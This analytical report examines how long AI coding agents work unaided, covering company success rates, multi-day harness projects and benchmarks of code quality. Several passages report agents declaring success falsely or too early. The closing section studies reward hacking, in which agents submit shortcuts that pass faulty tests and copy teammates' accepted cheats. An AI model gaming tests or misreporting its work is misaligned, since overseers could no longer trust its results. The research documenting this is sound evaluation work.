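Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping at each new model release, which suggests that users were gradually learning to use abilities the models already had. Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also contrasts the 42-minute turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

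The contrast with METR is the weakest evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it compares how long tasks take a person with how long the agent runs. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about three and a half hours of human work, which isn't far below the 50% horizon. Few people would delegate tasks that the agent fails half the time. If Opus 4.5's success rate declined with task length in the same way as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about an hour of human work, or 12 minutes of running at the same speed. By that standard, users who let it run for 42 minutes were already taking a considerable risk.

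The other evidence also has more than one possible explanation. If people took a few weeks to discover what each new model could do, turns would lengthen gradually even without any long-unused ability. Anthropic released several better models between August and December, which could explain both the higher success rate and the fall in interventions among its staff.

Most short turns probably have nothing to do with how much developers trust the agent. A developer who asks where the program stores invoices wants a quick answer, even if the model could work all day. A precise request can also shorten a turn by saving the agent a search. But in Anthropic's later study of who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions, experts' messages led to more than twice as many actions as novices' messages, so good instructions seem more likely to lengthen turns overall.

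Users are often right to be cautious, too. In almost a third of interruptions, they supplied context or corrections that Claude needed, and a user who had left Claude unattended might have returned to a wrong result. But in another 31%, users interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much, or because they had already received enough help or wanted to take over. Claude might have finished some of those tasks if they had let it continue.

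Agents could therefore probably work alone for longer than people let them, particularly where people approve long series of harmless commands, but turn lengths don't measure how much longer. A better test would be to choose at random which of a set of similar tasks people may interrupt, then compare the two groups on how much of the finished work people accept and how long they spend repairing it.

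### How often OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's reports on its own researchers come closer to such a test because they record whether tasks succeeded. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI agent to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months covered, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

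In November, OpenAI used an updated method to estimate how often agents finished without any intervention. EconoTimes gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The seven-hour invoice export belongs in the second group. If it were a typical OpenAI task, an agent left to work on it overnight would finish about one time in three. A model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tests would be expected to finish it about four times in five.

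The remaining 65% of tasks include some that agents finished after a person helped. If half of all successes in this group still involved an intervention in October, agents completed about 70% of the tasks in total. This is a rough guess because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The second kind of work seems harder to do without guidance, because the code has to work correctly and quickly within a large existing system, whereas monitoring mostly requires recognising and reporting trouble. Differences in task length may also explain part of the gap, but EconoTimes doesn't report how long the tasks in each category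 were.

### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated parts of AI research and development but that people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

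Google's 12% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35% or 46%, because Google counted code changes of every size and OpenAI counted tasks of a certain length. A change could fall in Google's other 88% because a person gave a single sentence of guidance. The 12% figure is good evidence that people still take part in most changes, but it doesn't show how much of their time this takes.

Anthropic uses a looser standard, under which Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, so the last step still depended on a person being available.

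Agents that often need help can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Company records suggest that agents can do much less alone than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% success. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times the estimate based on OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the estimate based on Google's.

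The METR time horizons in these ratios are estimates. Naam derived them from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The ratios of 33 and 41 use scores matched to the companies' models. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Using that model instead makes the ratios about four times as large.

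Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives company horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure can be checked approximately by fitting METR's formula to the two groups of tasks above. If the typical lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups, the results are:

| Horizon for unaided work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
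| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's 12 minutes is thus a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data, but small errors in the data could change it a lot. Agents finished fewer than half the tasks in each group, so estimating the 80% horizon means extrapolating to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group. If the two October percentages were each off by one point, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes, while the 50% horizon would only vary between about 2 hours and 2 hours 25 minutes.

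The gap is smaller at 50% success. In METR's latest tests, the horizon is about a working week, roughly 18 times the figure of 2 hours 13 minutes. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, and in the calculation above it hardly grew. But the 50% horizon rose more than two and a half times in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

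Errors in the benchmark figures are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, and the lower end of its confidence interval was under 6 hours. If Naam's benchmark horizon were too long by the same proportion, the ratio of 33 would fall to about 15. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas the estimates for OpenAI's tasks may assume someone who knows the code. If a newcomer needs twice as long, the ratio falls further, to about 7.

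### Explanations for the gap

Naam's main explanation is that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score, so they tend to choose ones with a clear goal and a definite answer. OpenAI's results for different kinds of work and METR's results on messier tasks are consistent with this.

Missing information could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks required a fact or a decision that only a person could provide, so no agent could finish them alone. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest. On GPT-5's curve from METR's tests, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5. The 50% horizon would fall proportionally much less, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about an hour and a half. If more than 20% of tasks needed a person, there would be no 80% horizon.

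This would help explain why OpenAI's 50% horizon can grow quickly while its 80% horizon barely changes. Naam's critics have raised the related objection that some tasks in company data may be impossible. Benchmarks contain few such tasks because their designers supply the necessary information and remove broken tasks.

Company records also count a task as not finished unaided whenever someone intervenes, even if the agent didn't need help. A researcher may take over because the agent is slow, as some Claude Code users do, and the record doesn't show whether the agent would have finished alone.

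Changes in what people delegate mostly affect the trend in completion rates. Suppose agents finish 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers raised the share of monitoring tasks from 30% to 60%, with serving-code tasks making up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Giving better agents harder work can also hide an improvement, and the growth in very large Codex requests suggests some people do this. For this reason, OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

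Finally, OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September charts. If it did the same in November, the true success rates could be higher or lower than reported. Suppose 40% of tasks in each group were uncertain. The October rate for two-to-four-hour tasks would be 28% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 68% if all had succeeded. Even if all had succeeded, the fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 35, so the exclusion can explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

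Messier tasks and missing information are the most convincing explanations. Better models should handle more of the messy tasks, but they can't make decisions that are the company's alone. OpenAI could help separate the two explanations by recording whether each intervention supplied a correction, a fact, a permission or a choice about what to do. If most were corrections, the share of tasks that agents finish alone should keep rising as models improve, but if most were choices, it could level off well below 100%, although a person might need only a minute to make each one.

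## What agents have built in runs of days and weeks

Agents in everyday use usually work alone only briefly, but several organisations have reported projects in which agents worked for days or weeks with little human input. In these projects, a harness divides the work into tasks short enough for an agent to finish, and a program or another agent chooses the next task whenever one ends. The organisations chose which of their projects to publish, so these examples are showcases.

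### How a harness sequences tasks

Separate sessions share no history, so an agent working on a long project has to keep its records in files. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes four files that guided an experiment at OpenAI. The first was a specification of what the product must do and should leave out, firm limits such as speed, and the checks that defined when the job was done. The second was a plan that divided the job into milestones, each with its own tests. The third contained instructions to follow the plan, avoid unrelated changes and fix any failure before going on. The agent used the fourth to record what it had finished, what it had decided and why, and which problems remained.

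A single agent usually takes the next unfinished milestone as its next task. Larger projects tend to use several kinds of agent. Planners study the project and write tasks, and workers carry them out. Testers check the results, because an agent's own statement that its code works is weak evidence. Each worker starts with a fresh context containing little beyond its task. Version control, which saves every change to the code, lets agents go back to a working version after a bad change and look up how an earlier attempt failed.

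The harness also needs a rule for when to stop, because models often report success too early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the strongest current models, still includes advice for turns that end before the work is done. A harness can run a fixed number of cycles, ask a separate agent to judge whether the work meets the goal, or continue until an automatic check finds nothing left to do.

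### One cycle of planning, coding and testing

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, describe a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that runs on top of existing harnesses such as Codex. It repeats a cycle in which the same model acts in turn as planner, developer and tester, with different instructions and permissions each time. Each cycle passes on the software itself (*A*) and the evidence from testing it (*E*). With a fixed specification *S*, cycle *t* works as follows:

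1. The planner reads *S*, *Eₜ₋₁* and *Aₜ₋₁*, and writes a development document *Dₜ*.
2. The developer changes *Aₜ₋₁* in line with *S* and *Dₜ*, which produces *Aₜ*.
3. The tester compares *Aₜ* with *S* and *Dₜ*, and writes *Eₜ*.

Suppose the invoicing company used this system for its export feature, and the latest test report showed that the export timed out on an account with 100,000 rows. The planner, which can read the code but not change it, has to pick one objective small enough that a failure is easy to trace, but complete enough to test. It might decide that the program should prepare large exports in the background and email a link. Its document would also list what must keep working, such as immediate downloads for small accounts, and what the tester should be able to observe, such as a link that opens a complete file.

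Only the developer can edit the software. The developer first runs the existing export to record how it behaves, then runs it again after each meaningful change and fixes what breaks. The planner's document doesn't specify the design, so the developer chooses how to store the files and send the email.

The tester receives a frozen copy of the result, which it can run but not repair. It tries the export as a customer would, then reads the code and logs to find the cause of any failure. A requirement counts as met only if the tester has a record of it working. The tester reports anything it couldn't confirm as a gap. If small accounts now had to wait for an email too, the planner would learn of this at the start of the next cycle.

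The planner in this example made a product decision, and no step in the cycle involves asking anyone about it. The tester would approve the emailed link because it matches the planner's document and the specification doesn't address that decision.

### Harness-of-Harness on benchmarks and a game

Yan and colleagues ran three cycles with each of three harness-model combinations and compared the results with a single ordinary pass by the same combination. They used 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, in which agents build playable games, and 15 from FrontierSWE, which covers large programming and research tasks. They also used ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy.

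| Harness and model | GameCraft-Bench score | FrontierSWE win rate | ProgramBench tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 44% → 71% | 60% → 67% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 25% → 44% | 45% → 58% |
| Pi with MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 35% → 64% | 36% → 53% |

The win rate is how often a configuration beat a randomly chosen rival from the same experiment. The nine relative gains average 52% and range from 10% to 83%. The smallest was for Codex on ProgramBench, where it already had the highest score.

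Some of the improvement came from doing more work. When the researchers told Codex to keep going for three ordinary passes on GameCraft-Bench, its score rose from 49.6 to 58.2, about 40% of the gain from three full cycles. The three full cycles also used a third more tokens, the word fragments that models process. But two full cycles scored 64.8 with fewer tokens than three ordinary passes, so the structure of the cycles also helped.

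The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Keeping the first plan for all three cycles lowered the GameCraft-Bench score by 8.1 points. Letting the planner write new plans without the test results lowered it by 6.3. These two comparisons are rare direct evidence of the value of task sequencing, since the agents built better games when earlier results determined what they did next. Starting each cycle from an empty folder lowered the score by 7.9 points and used about a third more tokens.

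In a longer test, the same laboratory had Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol build *Fusepoint*, a shooting game in which the player has to defuse a bomb. People chose the goal, gave guidance on visual style, and wrote the requirements, which specified a five-minute mission, two positions to capture in order, a three-stage defusal, 18 enemies in groups of three, five and ten, and separate endings for success and failure. The planner chose every task after that. The tester checked the running game's response to the keyboard, its sound and its 3D graphics. Over 70 cycles, which took several days, people intervened only to restore network connections and access to the model.

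The agents delivered a complete, playable game with some faults. By the 70th cycle they had closed 65 of the 81 recorded problems. Later changes brought back 17 problems that the tester had confirmed as fixed. The backlog grew during the first 27 cycles and began to shrink only after the 49th, when the planner was adding fewer features. The tester and the developer were the same model, so both could have overlooked the same faults. It is also much easier for a tester to confirm that 18 enemies appear than to judge whether they are fun to fight.

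### A design tool in 25 hours

In Choi's experiment, one agent running GPT-5.3-Codex started with an empty folder and full permissions. Choi chose the goal, a design tool for laying out screens and graphics, and supplied a detailed specification. The agent turned the specification into milestones and worked through them for about 25 hours without interruption, using about 13 million tokens and writing about 30,000 lines of code. After each milestone it ran tests and other automatic checks, and fixed any failures before continuing. Choi could leave for hours and catch up by reading a status file.

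The finished tool let several people edit a design at once, leave comments, return to earlier versions and export the result as code. Choi considers it real and testable but "not perfect or production-ready". Choi works for the company that sells Codex, but this is a modest claim. The experiment shows that an agent could stay on one job for a day when it was clear what counted as finished.

### A web browser in a week

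Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, attempted a much larger project in early 2026. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a new web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin chose a browser because it is complex and has many parts that need to work together.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes early arrangements that failed. A single agent with a detailed plan lost track of the work and kept declaring success, even though Lin repeatedly told it to continue. Lin then tried agents of equal rank, which claimed tasks in a shared file. Each had to lock the file before writing to it, but agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have. An alternative without locks caused fewer delays, but the agents still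 avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, since none was responsible for the whole project.

Next, Lin gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote a complete plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This worked better, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to problems that the workers discovered. Lin then had the executor do the planning as well and run continuously. That gave it too much to do, and it would pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself or claim to have finished.

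In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report of its work and any concerns or unexpected findings, which the planner uses to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble when they work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

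At its busiest, Cursor's system made about 1,000 commits an hour, and it made 10 million tool calls over a week. Lin didn't require every commit to work. When the system had that rule, many agents rushed to fix the same small error and got in one another's way. Without it, the number of errors stayed small and steady, though Lin suggests that software would need a final clean-up before release.

According to Lin, nobody had to intervene once the run had started, and thousands of agents produced work that was "almost entirely runnable". Cursor never intended the browser for outside use. The critic embedding-shape objected in *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* that the company had "implied success without evidence". The objection is a fair one to make of Lin's first account, which gave the amount of code, a link to it and a screenshot, but no figures for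 how many web pages the browser displayed correctly. Those figures matter because a browser can contain a million lines of code and still fail on most websites. Cursor could have reported a score from one of the public test suites for browsers.

People also did a good deal of work between runs. Lin's early instructions told the agents to implement web standards and fix bugs, and the agents spent their time on features that few sites use. Lin had assumed the browser would be reasonably fast, but had to add explicit instructions and time limits before the agents worked on speed. An early version, which couldn't run the JavaScript programs that make web pages interactive, had a structure unsuited to growing into a full browser. Lin blames the original specification for that structure.

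The agents recovered much better from technical problems. After a major reorganisation left the code badly broken, they got it working again within a few days. They could see for themselves that the code was broken, but a person had to notice that they were building the wrong features.

### Two proofs with an exact automatic check

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Agents therefore have a fixed target and learn automatically when a step is wrong. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

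People chose the goal and wrote its one-line statement in Lean. According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The work succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. The agents used these links to decide what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build Prove2Me, explains that people and agents can work on different parts of a proof in parallel. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally suggested priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

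Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the agents' work. On the fifth morning, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Before trying to prove a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, to avoid wasting time on a false one. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false statement, but another found a counterexample before any agent began to prove it.

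The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. If each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right without any checking, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 5%. Lean rejects a faulty proof, so the agent can try again before other agents build on its work. The finished proof is correct, but Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code isn't in a form that Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs, would accept.

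Anthropic later repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the earlier one. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks in a shared database. Unlike Cursor's shared file, a database can handle many agents writing at once. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

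People gave these agents more help at the start, including 59 statements to prove on the way to the theorem and 47 smaller results from the first run. The 28.7-hour run time can mislead, because if all the agents were active throughout, they worked for a combined total of more than three years.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the work produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents the initial blueprint that people gave the agents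 and credits 31 human contributors. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Because people directed the agents, the 24 days can't count as one unattended run.

Work toward a fixed target can still require judgment. Axiom found 34 places where the formal proof had to depart noticeably from the published one. The most serious involved a false claim in a 1986 paper. 虎嗅网 reports that the company worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, specialists in the field, to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

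A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing planned for such problems in its work on part of the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that when the team's system finds something doubtful in the source papers, it pauses and asks people to decide. The system's longest single run lasted just over nine days. Its results built on one another, and in one proof the longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels.

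### Product decisions in the long runs

The Fermat project contained almost no product decisions. Once people had fixed the statement of the theorem, any valid proof would do, so choosing how to prove it was an execution decision. The agents verified a theorem that mathematicians already accepted. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

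Moving existing software to new technology also has a fairly fixed target, because the program should normally keep doing what it did before. In another Cursor project, agents spent more than three weeks replacing the framework behind the company's own editor, making about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed automatic checks but still needed careful human review. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models helped engineers complete moves of this kind that would otherwise have been infeasible.

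The browser had published standards to follow and existing browsers to imitate, but building it involved product decisions. Users would care which features worked first and how long a page took to load. The agents handled both badly until Lin gave clearer instructions. The design tool was also a familiar kind of product, and Choi's specification probably settled most of the important questions. The agent would have had to decide smaller ones, such as what happens when two people move the same object at once.

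*Fusepoint* probably left the agents the most freedom, since the story, the difficulty of the fights and the layout of the map all affect whether anyone enjoys a game. The requirements had already set its length, enemies and endings. A new game is harder to dismiss as copying than a browser, and building one to this description suggests that agents can make many small product decisions well enough to produce something playable, though it doesn't show that they would have picked a game people wanted.

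The same distinction applies to newer examples. Rakt (2026), in *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d'exploitation en 8 jours*, reports that Anthropic's latest model created a new operating system in eight days. The build time alone doesn't show whether the agents mainly reproduced the behaviour of existing systems, which would be an achievement of execution, or decided what a new system should offer that existing ones don't.

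None of the three main software projects had customers, so if the agents made a poor choice, Cursor could start again with better instructions without disrupting anyone's business. The projects therefore provide little evidence about how well agents make decisions that depend on private knowledge of customers, need authority to commit a company, or take months to prove right or wrong.

These runs are much stronger evidence about sequencing. Agents can divide a large goal into tasks, choose the next one based on earlier results, and continue for days without a person assigning them work. But people chose the goal in every case, and often had to explain it in detail. Before Cursor's week without intervention, Lin had revised the instructions several times after seeing what the agents built. Counting only interventions during the final run would miss those decisions.

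## What goes wrong as unattended runs grow longer

Most of the longest agent projects that organisations have published ended once the software ran. Nobody had to keep adding features to Cursor's browser for a year or trust it with customers' records. Longer use exposes problems that a first working version can hide. The code may become hard to change, contain defects that the tests miss, or pass its tests only because an agent cheated. An agent with access to live systems can also delete something people need.

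### Code that becomes harder to change

A programmer adding a feature can attach it to the existing code or first reorganise that code so the feature fits (refactoring). Attaching is quicker, and both versions may pass the same tests. But a program that has had ten features attached without refactoring may depend on one enormous function that is hard to edit without breaking something.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' code changes as they extend it. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 successive requests. The agent starts with an empty folder. For each later request, it gets only the new requirements and its own code, without the tests or its earlier conversations. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. The second request adds two more languages, the next two add more advanced searches and automatic fixes, and the fifth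 adds another three languages. An agent that wrote its first version around Python alone faces large rewrites at the second and fifth requests.

The researchers scored the structure of the code separately from whether it worked. Their "erosion" score uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

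Erosion is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200 and each small one weighs 4 × √25 = 20, so erosion is 50%. A second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns.

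The researchers calculated the same scores for 473 public Python projects:

| | Agents' code | Public projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The rates of increase are hard to compare because a step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step in a public project is the gap between two sampled changes, which could be large or tiny. The difference in erosion level is more convincing. Little-known hobby projects had about the same erosion as major ones (33% and 37%), so the agents' high scores probably aren't due only to their programs being new and obscure.

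None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test for 14.8% of requests, or 28.1% excluding tests carried over from earlier requests. Across all models, the code passed the core tests for 65% of requests at the start of a problem and 36% at the end. But later requests may simply be harder. To show that untidy code caused the failures, researchers would have to give agents the same late request on tidy and untidy versions of a program.

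Newer models have improved less here than on most coding tests. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra fully solved the highest share of requests, 16.3%. Its verbosity is half that of GPT-5.5, but its erosion is slightly higher. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at a higher reasoning effort lowered erosion from 70% to 50%, but it quadrupled the cost and did not increase the share of requests solved.

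Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling agents to avoid sloppy code. This cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of requests it solved fell to 9.2%. For every model except GPT-5.4, the code still usually deteriorated from one request to the next.

Dex Horthy, founder of HumanLayer, describes a similar experience with real software in Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*. For three or four months, the company let agents build a system under light supervision and left questionable code in place to see whether they could recover. The system grew to 30,000 to 40,000 lines, with four separate processes that exchanged messages in several ways. HumanLayer eventually abandoned all of it. Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate the code they read, so each poor choice makes others more likely.

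HumanLayer sells tools that help engineers keep control of such choices, and it had no second team building the same system under closer supervision for comparison. The company deliberately left bad code in place, so its experiment can't show whether regular refactoring would have saved the project. SlopCodeBench didn't test that remedy either.

Scheduled refactoring is nevertheless a sensible precaution. A program can compute the erosion score quickly, so a harness could trigger a clean-up whenever the score passes a limit. The agent might stay under the limit by splitting a large function into pieces that make no sense on their own. A company could guard against this by tracking what each new feature costs, since the average cost of a request in SlopCodeBench more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end. The clean-up may also need to suit the model, because Orlanski found that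 Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction.

### Defects that the tests miss

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026) that many apparently successful long runs have failed without anyone noticing. In what he calls "silent failing", an agent gets a task wrong, reports success, and builds more work on the mistake. Gorman believes there is no corroborated evidence that anyone has achieved reliable autonomy over long runs.

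The article offers little evidence of its own. Gorman says that mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them, usually reveals a high probability of broken code. The technique is a good way to find weak tests, but the article gives no results from it. Gorman also says, without giving test results, that a web browser and a C compiler built by agents didn't work. The claim about the browser, which was Cursor's, goes further than the published record supports.

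The broadest version of the claim is wrong, because 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day and a proof checker accepted it. But ordinary software rarely has such a strict check, and recent benchmarks support much of what Gorman says about ordinary software.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes the closest test. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, such as updating a program that runs Lua code to support the next version of the language. The agent has two to four hours for each step and always continues from its own code. Hidden tests, based where possible on official specifications or existing programs, then check the result. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine recent models, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts.

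Across all the models, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure. Mistakes that carry forward would explain this gap, but a difficult task could also produce several failures in a row. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate the two explanations by starting agents from a correct solution to the earlier steps.

In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. Such reports were weak evidence of success, since steps with one still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were stronger evidence, as its steps failed 26% of the time with such a report and 43% overall.

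Agents often stopped once their own tests passed, though such tests tend to reflect the agent's misunderstandings. The tests supplied with a task can also have gaps. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every visible test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only 2 of the visible tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. In successful runs, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program.

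Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, tested earlier models on 20 larger projects, including a C compiler and a chat service like Slack. They estimated that each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They did 1,300 runs in total, across 13 combinations of model and harness. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 26% of runs, according to ZenML's *Project-Scale Autonomous Coding Agent Benchmarking with Multi-Hour Trajectories* (2026).

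Desai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 526 of the failures by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 42% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15% |
| The agent stopped too early | 8% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4% |

Poor checking was rarely the main cause of the failures, but 99.6% of them showed some sign of it. Better testing might have exposed nearly all the faults before the agent submitted its work, though the agent might not have been able to fix them.

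Both benchmarks set a high standard, because a run succeeds only if it passes every hidden check. A company might accept a program that fails one obscure test in a thousand, but it would need to know which test failed, and the agent's report would often leave that out.

Independent testers are the best reply to Gorman's objection. A tester of the invoice export could compare the totals in the file with those on the website, or open the file in a real accounting program. The tester doesn't have to be a person, but it needs a source of the right answer other than the developer agent's code and tests.

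### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work it is meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking. In SWE-Marathon, agents took at least one step towards a shortcut in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. The benchmark's checks caught every shortcut the researchers identified. GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

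In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick up this behaviour from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could either submit a correct program and fail the test or report the fault.

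When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests could also start the cheating. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record without it.

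Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. An acceptance label may act as permission to cheat, and the cheat itself shows a method that works. Marking the work as rejected removes any such permission, but other agents can still copy the method if the harness leaves the work where they can read it.

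Fresh sessions seem to reduce cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Warnings also reduced cheating. In networks of 256 agents, a single planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds, but only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, warnings were much less effective, and 82% of agents cheated despite them.

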